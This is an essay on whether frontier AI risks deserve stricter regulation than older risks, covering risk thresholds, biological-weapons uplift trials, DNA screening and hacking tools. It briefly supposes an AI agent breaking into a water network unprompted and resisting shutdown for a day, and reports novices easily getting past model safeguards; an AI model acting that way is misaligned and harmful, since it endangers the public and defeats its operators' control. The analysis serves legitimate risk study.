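# Frontier AI as a new source of old hazards and as a new class of hazard

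## The new-risk bias objection and the two kinds of AI hazard

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and developers worry about two kinds of hazard, or possible cause of serious harm, from these models. People could grow pathogens and break into computer networks long before AI, but a capable model may now let them do it faster or with less training, an added ability that specialists call uplift. In such cases AI is a new source of an old hazard. Other hazards could not have existed before AI. The main example is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system (definitions differ on whether they could regain control later). If this danger is real, it belongs to a new class of hazard, and nobody has yet settled how much of it is acceptable.

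The difference between the two kinds of hazard matters for the new-risk bias objection. Critics of regulation have long complained of this bias, the tendency to regulate new risks more strictly than old risks of equal size. Every regulator, company or society has some risk tolerance, the likelihood and severity of risk that it accepts. Applied to AI, the complaint becomes a consistency objection, that AI should face no stricter tolerance than comparable risks people already accept.

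### Huber's old-new division

The modern form of the complaint goes back to Peter Huber's 1983 magazine article *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*. Huber argued that American law handles risks by two procedures, and that the age of a risk usually decides which one applies. Old risks get "standard setting," in which a firm can operate until an agency orders it to change, and the agency first needs evidence of harm. New risks get "screening," in which the firm must ask for permission in advance and show that its product is acceptable. Congress set standards for cars and coal burning but required screening for aircraft and new nuclear plants. It also had the Environmental Protection Agency screen major new chemicals but only set standards for those already in use.

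Screening new products and setting standards for existing ones place the burden of proof on different parties. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could tighten the rules on benzene. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject a new food additive just because it does not know whether the additive is safe. Screening therefore admits only what is acceptably safe, while standard setting removes only what is unacceptably hazardous. A risk between those two thresholds stays on the market if it is old and is kept off if it is new.

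Cost widens the gap between how regulators treat old and new risks. In 1981 the Supreme Court approved a limit on cotton dust that, by OSHA's estimate, would leave 15 percent of textile workers with the lung disease byssinosis, because a stricter limit would have cost the industry too much. Huber noted that cost rarely carries the same weight under screening laws, which also make the applicant pay for the evidence. A manufacturer that must spend $20 million on tests to license a pesticide, but expects to make only $19 million from selling it, will not apply, however safe the pesticide is.

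Huber attributed most of this to politics. Legislators think keeping a new product out does little harm, because no factory has to change its methods and the consumers who would have benefited never learn what they missed. Huber gave psychology a minor role, but Sunstein gave it a larger one in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they focus on what a new activity might take away, and that unfamiliar risks worry them more than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are statistically larger. These explanations suggest why the law might err, but whether it has erred about a given technology depends on the size of the risk.

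### What the objection assumes

Drawn out of Huber's account and applied to AI, the consistency objection runs as follows.

1. There is a comparator, an existing activity with the same kind of hazard, whose accepted risk can serve as a yardstick.
2. The risk from the AI model is of similar size to the risk from the comparator, or smaller.
3. Regulators ought to apply the same tolerance to risks of the same kind and size.
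4. So the model should face no stricter tolerance than the comparator does.

The third step is a principle of fairness that few people would reject in the abstract. The dispute is about the first two steps, which are at least partly matters of fact.

Crops are a case where both hold up well. Marchant (2008), in *Lessons for New Technologies*, extended the complaint to a range of emerging technologies and proposed that the law should not discriminate against a product because of how it was made. Breeders can make a plant resistant to a herbicide by genetic engineering, or they can produce a similar trait by exposing seeds to chemicals or radiation and keeping the useful mutants. American and European regulators put the engineered plant through stringent controls and, in Marchant's account, let the mutant pass freely. The comparator here is about as close as one can be. Marchant also quoted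 the US National Research Council's finding that the transgenic process brought "no new categories of risk" compared with conventional breeding.

That finding places engineered crops among the new sources of old hazards. Without it, a regulator could not use the comparison with ordinary crops to decide how strict to be. Somebody has to establish the same thing separately for each technology. Marchant lists AI among the promising technologies threatened with unfair treatment, along with animal cloning and radio-frequency tags, but including it there doesn't establish what kind of risk it poses.

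The first premise also requires that people have accepted the existing danger. Terrorist attacks occurred before AI, but no government considers any number of them acceptable. Governments do accept the risk that comes with useful activities a terrorist could exploit, such as teaching chemistry. An argument from consistency therefore has to compare the model with an activity of that sort, not just point out that attacks already happen.

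Huber wanted a stronger conclusion, which required the further premise that the new product displaces an older, more dangerous one. He wrote that most new products do not "add to" the burden of risk but "substitute for" something. His best example is the FDA's ban on bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic, because small amounts of the carcinogenic material leached into the drink. Glass soda bottles sometimes exploded, and before plastic came along they injured tens of thousands of Americans a year, but the FDA had no legal power to compare the two. If the new product does displace a more dangerous one, treating it more strictly is unfair and also causes more injuries, because people keep using the older product. Regulation's *Redistributing Risk* (1985) applied the point to electricity, arguing that a new power plant, which must meet stricter standards and usually sits in a more remote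 place, displaces power and risk produced elsewhere.

How often new technologies displace greater risks is a separate question. In 1983 Huber called new technologies "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace, but he supported this with only a few well-chosen examples. In his later essay *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, he wrote more carefully that they are safer "on average". That could be true even if one new technology were far more dangerous than anything before it. Huber also limited his remedy to new products that are functional substitutes for old ones. In those cases, he wanted one agency to judge both by the same criteria.

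AI models replace an older risk in some of their uses but not in others. A model that takes over a task from a more error-prone system is a substitute for it. A model that helps somebody plan an attack is not a substitute, because its help adds to the manuals and tools the attacker already had. Loss of control has no older version to replace. A model might lower total risk in another way, for instance by speeding up work on vaccines, and Huber, who wanted agencies to look at aggregate risk, would insist on counting that. It would be a benefit to weigh against the hazard, but it would not make the hazard a replacement for an older one.

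Huber foresaw two replies. The first was that nobody can measure risks of this kind. He answered that regulation would then be futile, since "you cannot rationally control what you cannot measure." His answer also weakens the consistency objection, because its second premise is a claim about measurement, and a person who cannot estimate the risk of loss of control cannot say that it is no larger than some risk already accepted. The second reply was that risks differ in kind, so a rare catastrophe cannot be compared with a common accident. He thought that so many distinctions would paralyse an agency with limited means, leaving old risks in place and keeping new ones out.

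### Gillette and Krier's reply

In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, the law professors Gillette and Krier (1990) discussed both the new-risk bias and the differences in kind. Their main target was a later article in which Huber asked courts to defer to expert agencies, but their argument also applies to his 1983 claim.

Gillette and Krier doubted that the system is biased against new technology at all. The victims of a mass-produced risk are numerous and scattered, the harm often appears years later, and each person's loss may be small, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay for the lawsuit or the lobbying. The producers are few, know one another, and each have a great deal at stake. Courts and agencies will then hear too little from the victims, which Gillette and Krier called access bias, and the result may be too much new risk instead of too little. They granted an exception, close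 to Huber's own examples, for officials who license drugs, who may be too strict because side effects bring blame and lost benefits go unnoticed. But they expected steady pressure from industry to weaken that strictness. Their argument rests on incentives and, like Huber's article, includes no count of cases. It does show that Huber could not infer an overall bias from the screening procedure alone.

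Gillette and Krier's other argument is that experts and lay people mean different things by "risk". Experts tend to mean expected deaths per year. Lay people also consider whether they chose the exposure, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether it could strike a whole community at once. Gillette and Krier drew on surveys in which the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked lay people to rank activities by riskiness and to estimate the annual deaths from each. The two sets of answers agreed only weakly, so lay people were judging riskiness by more than deaths, and mistaken death tolls do not fully explain why their rankings differed from the experts'.

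Gillette and Krier gave the example of a choice between two actions. The first carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths spread at random across a country, and the second carries a 1 in 1,200 chance of wiping out a city of 100,000. The first has the higher expected toll, 100 deaths against about 83. They held that a rational person could still choose the first, because the second would also destroy a community and every relationship in it. They concluded that experts and the public have "competing rationalities", and that technical skill does not give anyone the authority to choose between them.

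This casts doubt on the consistency objection's second premise. Two risks may be equal in expected deaths but unequal in most other respects, and loss of control would differ from nearly any comparator because people could not stop or correct it. Unfamiliarity is also among the things that trouble the public, but a regulator who gives it weight for its own sake has adopted the new-risk bias under another name. Irreversibility is a better reason for strictness because it does not depend on novelty. As Gillette and Krier pointed out, people cannot learn by trial and error from a mistake they cannot undo.

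### Marginal risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI brought the two kinds of hazard into the measurement of AI risk. They asked how a company or regulator should state in advance how much risk is too much. AI companies had mostly written capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold would instead be set by the likelihood and severity of harm.

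Such a threshold can refer to the whole of a risk or only to the part that AI adds. Where AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually have it refer to the added part. They contrast this with cases where AI creates a new danger, for which their example is a "rogue AI", a system that escapes human control and does harm on its own. The added part is the marginal risk:

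marginal risk = risk with the model − baseline

The baseline is the level of risk without the model that somebody is judging. Take an invented case. Without a certain model, the probability that some group carries out a particular kind of attack in a given year is 1.0 in 1,000. With the model in circulation it is 1.2 in 1,000. Then

marginal risk = 0.0012 − 0.0010 = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000 a year. If such an attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll rises from 10 deaths a year to 12, and the model accounts for two of them. Now suppose that the danger could not arise without the model and that its yearly probability with the model is 2 in 10,000. The baseline is zero, the subtraction changes nothing, and marginal risk and total risk are the same number.

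Koessler and colleagues insist on stating the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people to begin with. The same is true of the invented figures. A rise from 1.0 to 1.2 in 1,000 is an increase of 20 percent and adds 2 in 10,000. A rise from 1 to 2 in a million is an increase of 100 percent but adds only 1 in a million, which is 200 times less. A rule written in percentages would therefore treat the smaller addition as the more serious one. It could not be applied to a new class of hazard at all, because calculating a percentage increase requires dividing by the baseline, which is zero.

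Absolute figures also partly answer the objection about bias. An added risk of 2 in 10,000 counts the same whether the hazard is as old as arson or began last year, so a regulator who holds both to the same limit has no double standard. But the formula does not supply that limit. In the first invented case, the regulator can at least look at how society treats the existing risk of 1 in 1,000, including how much it spends on prevention and which activities it allows despite the danger. When the baseline is zero, there is no such record, so even if the added risk can be estimated, the regulator has to decide some other way whether it is acceptable.

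One way to set a risk tolerance for AI is to borrow one from another industry. Regulators of other industries have often copied tolerances from one another, and the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear plants with coal, a competing source of electricity. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this approach will work for AI, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits. They suggest that regulators may need to weigh costs and benefits directly, which they admit is extremely difficult.

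The subtraction is also difficult in practice. The baseline has to be set first, then the threshold, and only then can the model's added risk be estimated; otherwise a company could choose the threshold to suit the result. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the estimates rely heavily on expert judgement. They also leave open whether the baseline should include AI models already in use, which can greatly change the estimate of added risk.

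### Four ways to sort a hazard

All this assumes that one can tell the two kinds of hazard apart. Koessler and colleagues note that "type of risk" has no standard definition, and that people group scenarios by their impact, their origin or some other feature. There are at least four possible tests: who acts, what harm results, whether a baseline exists, and whether a regulator has already set a tolerance. In easy cases the tests agree. When a criminal uses a model to write a more convincing fraudulent email, the actor is a person, the harm is familiar, its rate is known, and existing law covers it.

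They need not agree. Suppose a software company tests its own products with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with computer tools. Nobody tells the agent to attack anyone, but it breaks into a water company's network and stops the pumps for two days. For the first day, the engineers who run the agent cannot shut it down. The water regulator has already set a yearly limit on the hours of interrupted supply it accepts.

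| Test | Question | Result for the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Did a person decide to cause the harm? | No: new class of hazard |
| Harm | Is the damage of a familiar kind? | Yes, a break-in and an outage: old hazard |
| Baseline | Was the risk above zero without the model? | Yes for break-ins in general; no for break-ins that nobody ordered |
| Tolerance | Has a regulator set an accepted level? | Yes for hours without water; no for an agent that its operators cannot stop |

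The examples in Koessler and colleagues do not settle the case, because they put cyberattacks on one side and rogue AI on the other, and this event is both. The baseline test looks the most exact of the four, but its result depends on how one describes the event. There is a long record of intrusions at utilities, but hardly any record of intrusions at utilities by software that no one sent, and every event is unprecedented if described narrowly enough. Both descriptions are accurate, but a developer who wants a lenient comparator will choose the broad one, and a critic who wants a strict rule will choose the narrow one.

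Which test is useful depends on what the answer is for. Calculating marginal risk requires the baseline, while anyone choosing defences should look at the actor, because the threat of prison may deter a burglar but not a program. The consistency objection depends on the last test, because it compares a new risk with one that people have accepted. In the imagined case, the objection is fair when applied to the outage. If the regulator tolerates a certain number of hours without water from burst pipes and human hackers, it needs a reason to treat the same hours differently when an AI agent causes them. The objection does not apply to the day when the engineers could not stop the agent, because no one has ever set a tolerance for that. A regulator could judge the two parts separately, but would have to avoid counting the same two days without water twice.

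## Biological weapons: AI beside laboratories, libraries and DNA suppliers

Biological weapons are much older than AI. In 1763 British personnel at Fort Pitt, now Pittsburgh, tried to infect Indigenous people using items from a smallpox hospital. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people in the city. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

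Before AI, anyone who wanted a biological weapon could find help, mostly from people who meant no harm. Scientists publish their methods, universities train microbiologists, and companies sell DNA by post. These are the obvious sources of help to compare with an AI model that answers biology questions, so the consistency objection should work here if it works anywhere.

### What governments accept from the older sources

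Governments have banned biological weapons by treaty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts that ban among those that treat some risks as "categorically intolerable". Governments do accept ordinary biology that an attacker could misuse, and more readily the further it is from a physical pathogen.

Knowledge is the least restricted. In the United States, students need no security clearance to study virology, and outside classified work, researchers and journals mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

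A 2002 federal law requires American laboratories to register with the government before they work with pathogens and toxins on an official list, and requires their staff to pass a security check. These rules cover private laboratories too, but the wider system of control has sometimes failed. The Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad for years, and some unlicensed laboratories operated until someone found them by accident, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Nobody decided to accept those failures, so they are a poor measure of what society tolerates.

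Gain-of-function studies, in which researchers make a pathogen more infectious or more harmful to understand it, fall between knowledge and material. In 2004 the US National Research Council published the Fink Report, which listed kinds of experiments that deserve review before they begin. Jackson and colleagues regard the resulting framework for "dual-use" research as the most technically mature attempt to govern dangerous capabilities by threshold. Executive Order 14292, signed in May 2025, required federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until the government had written a new policy. The suspension worked through grants, so it did not cover privately funded laboratories.

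The rules on synthetic DNA changed most recently. Responsible suppliers compare each order with known pathogens and toxins, and if they find a match, they investigate the customer before making the DNA. The US health department has recommended such checks for years, in guidance that ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarises, but there is no penalty for ignoring the recommendation. Jason Gammack, whose company sells DNA, called the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and complained that a supplier who skips the checks may win the order.

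On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who takes federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

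The policy leaves out companies, individuals and laboratories without federal funds, so a supplier that serves only such customers does not have to change its practices. It also covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, a gap that the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall pointed out to *Science*, as relayed by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. NIST has to do much of the work without guaranteed funding. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggested that foreign suppliers may adopt American checks to keep their access to the American market.

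The numbers in the DNA policy, as NTI describes it, are lengths of DNA and periods of years, not an accepted probability of an attack. The nearest thing to a numerical target comes from Sentinel Bio, a private funder of biosecurity work. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), its staff aim for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers in 2030, and for 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These percentages would measure how well a safeguard works, which is only one of the things that determine the risk.

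A regulator who wants to treat AI like the older sources can therefore follow the pattern of being lenient with knowledge and strict with materials, but has no figure to apply. A chatbot supplies knowledge, so the pattern seems to favour leniency.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Whether a chatbot supplies only what a library does is partly an empirical question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested it in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The trial randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block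 dangerous biology questions. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the trial and each had a seat on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.

Participants worked without an instructor for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use as a tool. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

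Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that they would count how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent), so AI made no detectable difference. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved far harder than they expected. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect in a trial like this one.

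The AI group did better on smaller measures. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few participants completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that novices were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with AI. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62, which would mean it more than doubles the chances. They put the probability that AI improves the chance of success at 85.5 percent. This analysis deserves less weight because the researchers turned to it only after the low completion rates had weakened the planned one, but it is a fairer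 summary than "no effect".

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. The trial measured help with laboratory skills, which are one part of building a weapon.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI. Most of the trial used models released by June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in August. How far the findings apply to a model released in late 2026 depends on why the novices failed.

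The participants may have lacked hands-on skill. Laboratory work involves tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If a lack of hands-on skill is the whole explanation, a more capable chatbot will not change much.

Alternatively, the models may have given bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think-tank RAND later read the participants' transcripts. They found frequent errors and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. As models improve, wrong answers become less of a barrier. In *ABC-Bench* (2026),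 a set of tests that combine biology with software, leading models already matched or beat human experts. An OpenAI model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA, so some of the manual work may not need a person.

Novices may also have been poor at getting useful answers from the models. On SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took and novices with AI scored 28 percent, but recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. A better interface could close some of that gap without any improvement in the model. In the laboratory trial, though, participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

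Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported much larger uplift on work done entirely at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information. Earlier studies of planning had found much less uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage, and a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to attack plans. The difference between the earlier and later results is consistent with the models' rapid improvement,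 but the tasks also differed.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial with a different baseline. Novices planned the reconstruction of a known virus with the help of either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a workable protocol should have, and the plans made with Beam scored lower. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The result suggests that Beam adds little for somebody who already has Kimi K3. The trial doesn't estimate how much either model helps beyond what a library provides, which is the comparison relevant to the consistency objection.

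The case for expecting more uplift from newer models therefore rests mainly on computer-based tests, and high scores on such tests have misled people once already. Before the 2025 trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 12 to 27 percent, which overestimated both the novices' ability and the AI's help. Newer models score higher, but neither the null result of 2025 nor the benchmarks of 2026 can settle how useful they would be in laboratory work.

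### Known weapons and novel ones

In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic was one of these companies.

Anthropic also distinguishes two capability thresholds in this field, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. This matters for the consistency objection because many older sources can help with a known weapon, while nobody has published a method for making an agent that does not exist yet.

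A novel biological agent is still an old hazard in that a person would choose to make and release it. The harm is also familiar, because new diseases arise naturally. The baseline risk before AI was above zero, since skilled laboratories could already alter pathogens, but there is hardly any record from which to estimate it.

Many existing safeguards work from lists, so they are poorly suited to novel agents. Gammack notes that most DNA screening looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, and that AI can redesign a sequence to reduce the resemblance while keeping the function. In October 2025 researchers reported computer tests in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past the screening software. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. American officials had planned to change the standard for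 screening DNA orders from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. The promised guidance had still not appeared eleven days before that date, as Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*.

In August 2026 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute published the genomes of 16 working viruses that AI had designed. The viruses infect only bacteria and may lead to new treatments. Designing a virus that would spread among people is a different and probably much harder problem, but the study makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

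A novel agent is best described as an old hazard that lacks the usual basis for comparison. The closest comparator is a laboratory that creates enhanced pathogens, and the US government suspended funding for that work. Treating a model past CB-2 consistently would mean doing something close to that.

### The library argument

The consistency objection is stronger for known agents. *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (SFist, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts showed the *New York Times* detailed and alarming chatbot answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, but they acknowledged that risks remained and said they were strengthening safeguards.

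The argument behind their reply is sound but limited. If a model gives an attacker nothing beyond what a library and a search engine give, it adds no risk, and restricting the model but not the library makes nobody safer. For the models of mid-2025, the main result of the laboratory trial gives the companies some support but is too imprecise to prove their case.

A model that provides only public information can still give uplift, which also matters for laws that exempt publicly available information. The control group in Zhang's study also had the internet, yet novices with AI were four times as accurate. A model can select and combine information that a novice would not have found or understood. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio described this as the difference between typing a question and "trying and probably failing to search for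 the pieces yourself". The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that one chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask, which suggests that a chatbot, unlike a book, can offer the next step unprompted. This is one expert's impression, however, and an expert can recognise a good answer where a novice cannot.

The objection is stronger if we suppose that a model helps somewhat more than a library but less than a university. Universities are allowed to train skilled virologists without a regulator approving each one, so a critic could ask why a less effective source of training should face stricter rules.

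A chatbot does not replace virology departments, so Huber's argument about substitutes does not count in its favor. It adds to the risk from older sources, even if each of them contributes more.

A model that gives each user far less ability than a doctorate could still create more total risk if it reaches enough people with bad intentions. A graduate programme takes years, admits few people and puts them in daily contact with supervisors who may notice something wrong. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

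Governments also tolerated the publication of methods in journals on the assumption that hardly anyone who wanted to commit mass murder had the skill to carry them out. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, told Transformer that most people do not want to do terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will bring the motive and the skill together. If it does, the past tolerance of publication is no guide to AI, because it depended on that skill being scarce.

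The evidence for this last reply is still thin. The 2025 trial found that skill remained scarce even with AI at hand. The reply's supporters can reasonably ask for caution while better trials are under way, but they cannot claim that the scarcity has already ended. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Small uplift, very large harm

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the best sceptical argument about uplift. An attacker must succeed at many steps in a row. With seven steps and a 50 percent chance at each, the chance of completing them all is

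0.5⁷ ≈ 0.0078

or less than 1 percent. Help with one or two steps leaves an attacker very likely to fail.

That is correct, but a regulator also has to multiply the chance of success by the harm. Take Olvera's 0.78 percent and add two invented figures: somewhere in the world one unskilled group makes a serious attempt every hundred years, and a success kills a million people. Expected deaths per year are then

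0.01 × 0.0078 × 1,000,000 ≈ 78

Most years would have no deaths, since 78 is an average over a very long time. To illustrate AI's possible effect, we can multiply the group's chance of success by each ratio from the pooled analysis of the laboratory trial. The ratios are only illustrative here because Hong and colleagues measured laboratory tasks, not attacks.

| Effect of AI on the chance of success | Chance per attempt | Expected deaths a year | Change |
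|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78% | 78 | 0 |
| × 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | 0.58% | 58 | −20 |
| × 1.42 (central estimate) | 1.11% | 111 | +33 |
| × 2.62 (top of the interval) | 2.05% | 205 | +127 |

Under the central estimate, an attempt still fails almost 99 times in 100, as Olvera would expect, but the model adds 33 expected deaths a year. That figure is high almost entirely because of the number of people a successful attack is assumed to kill. If an attack killed five people, as the anthrax letters did, the same uplift would add about one death every 6,000 years.

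The table also shows how little the trial narrows the question. Its interval runs from 20 lives saved each year to 127 lost, and a regulator who waits for a statistically significant result might still be waiting while the risk grows. For this reason, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose building a margin of safety into thresholds. They also recommend judging any increase in risk against an appropriate base case, which here is the 78 deaths expected without AI.

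If AI helped at several steps, its effects could multiply, but it would be wrong to estimate the total by raising 1.4 to the power of the number of steps. The researchers' model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, while simple multiplication would have predicted about 2.7. Even a tiny probability can also look alarming when multiplied by a large enough death toll. A journal article or a virology course might also raise an attacker's chances slightly, and the same million deaths would have to go into that calculation. A regulator who applies this reasoning to AI but never to older sources would be guilty of new-risk bias.

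### Tightening the old rules

If a model and a DNA supplier carry similar risks but only the model faces strict rules, a government can treat them equally by relaxing the rules on the model or tightening those on the supplier. The fairness principle in the consistency objection gives no reason to prefer relaxing the rules.

The second is already happening with synthetic DNA. The November policy came amid concern that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to produce, so AI has changed how officials see the older risk from DNA suppliers. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could go further. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the first would have the Secretary of Commerce require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, regardless of federal funding. Major American suppliers support a law for the whole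 market because it would stop careless competitors from undercutting them. Since the industry itself is asking for stricter rules, the current ones are weak evidence that society has considered the present risk and found it acceptable. The leniency towards private buyers looks more like unfinished legislation than a tolerance of risk that AI developers could also claim.

The case for tighter rules is weaker for publication and teaching. Screening a DNA order delays some customers and costs suppliers money, but vetting every virology student or paper would slow the research that produces vaccines. Some scientists warn that limits on AI's biological abilities could likewise hold back drug discovery. A consistent regulator would weigh those benefits for AI models as well as for universities, but could still set different rules for each source, because suppliers can check an order for a dangerous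 sequence far more easily than a lecturer can check a student's intentions.

Stricter control of materials would also reduce the risk that AI adds. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the attacker whether the advice came from a chatbot or a textbook. If universal screening halved the chance of success in the invented example, expected deaths without AI would fall from 78 a year to 39, and the central estimate of the deaths added by the model would fall from 33 to about 16. AI developers who find the limits on their models too strict therefore have a practical reason to support tougher rules for DNA suppliers. Gronvall considers screening only one tool among many and would add spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also reduce the harm from natural outbreaks.

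## Cyberattack: AI beside existing hacking tools

Cyberattacks happen every day, and police, insurers and security firms count them, whereas biological attacks are so rare that estimating their expected toll required an invented attack rate. Software that helps people break into computers has also been in use for decades. A regulator can therefore look up how much damage hackers do and which sources of hacking help the law permits.

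### What the law permits

Whether hacking is a crime depends mostly on permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, as does Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990. The British act now also covers anyone who supplies a tool intending it to be used for such a crime, or believing it probably will be. Neither act bans hacking tools as such, because honest people need them. Penetration testers, for example, use them to break into a client's network, with the client's consent, and find the weak points before a criminal does.

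Much of the testers' software is free. Anyone can download Metasploit, a widely used collection of tools, without giving a reason. LockBit, a criminal group that spread ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), repurposed free tools meant for legal work, according to American officials cited in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

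Governments also accept, and even pay for, the publication of security flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database adds more than 30,000 a year. Users learn from it what to fix, but attackers can use the same information to find targets. Murray and colleagues cite British officials who found that criminal use of a flaw often surges just after a fix is released, while a tenth of devices may still lack the fix four months later.

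Selling exploits, which are working methods of using a software flaw, is also legal in many cases. Software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws privately, and brokers buy exploits and resell them to governments. Export controls set some limits. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 states on exports of arms and sensitive technology, added certain tools for delivering and controlling "intrusion software" to their list of controlled goods. In 2017, after security researchers protested, the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to incidents. The controls also generally exclude publicly available software, which covers most free testing tools.

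The law places few restrictions on hacking knowledge and tools, prohibits unauthorised use, and restricts sales to some foreign buyers. As with biology, it sets no acceptable number of attacks. But computing has no equivalent of the DNA supplier who can refuse an order, because a hacker with a capable tool needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

### The record of losses

Cyberattack has the best-measured baseline of any AI hazard. Murray and colleagues could draw on a survey of 5,000 security and technology managers in 14 countries, on police reports, and on ransom payments that analysts traced through cryptocurrency, which totaled $813 million in 2024. Estimates of the total damage from cybercrime run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Researchers at Google have also studied more than 12,000 incidents in which people tried to use AI in attacks.

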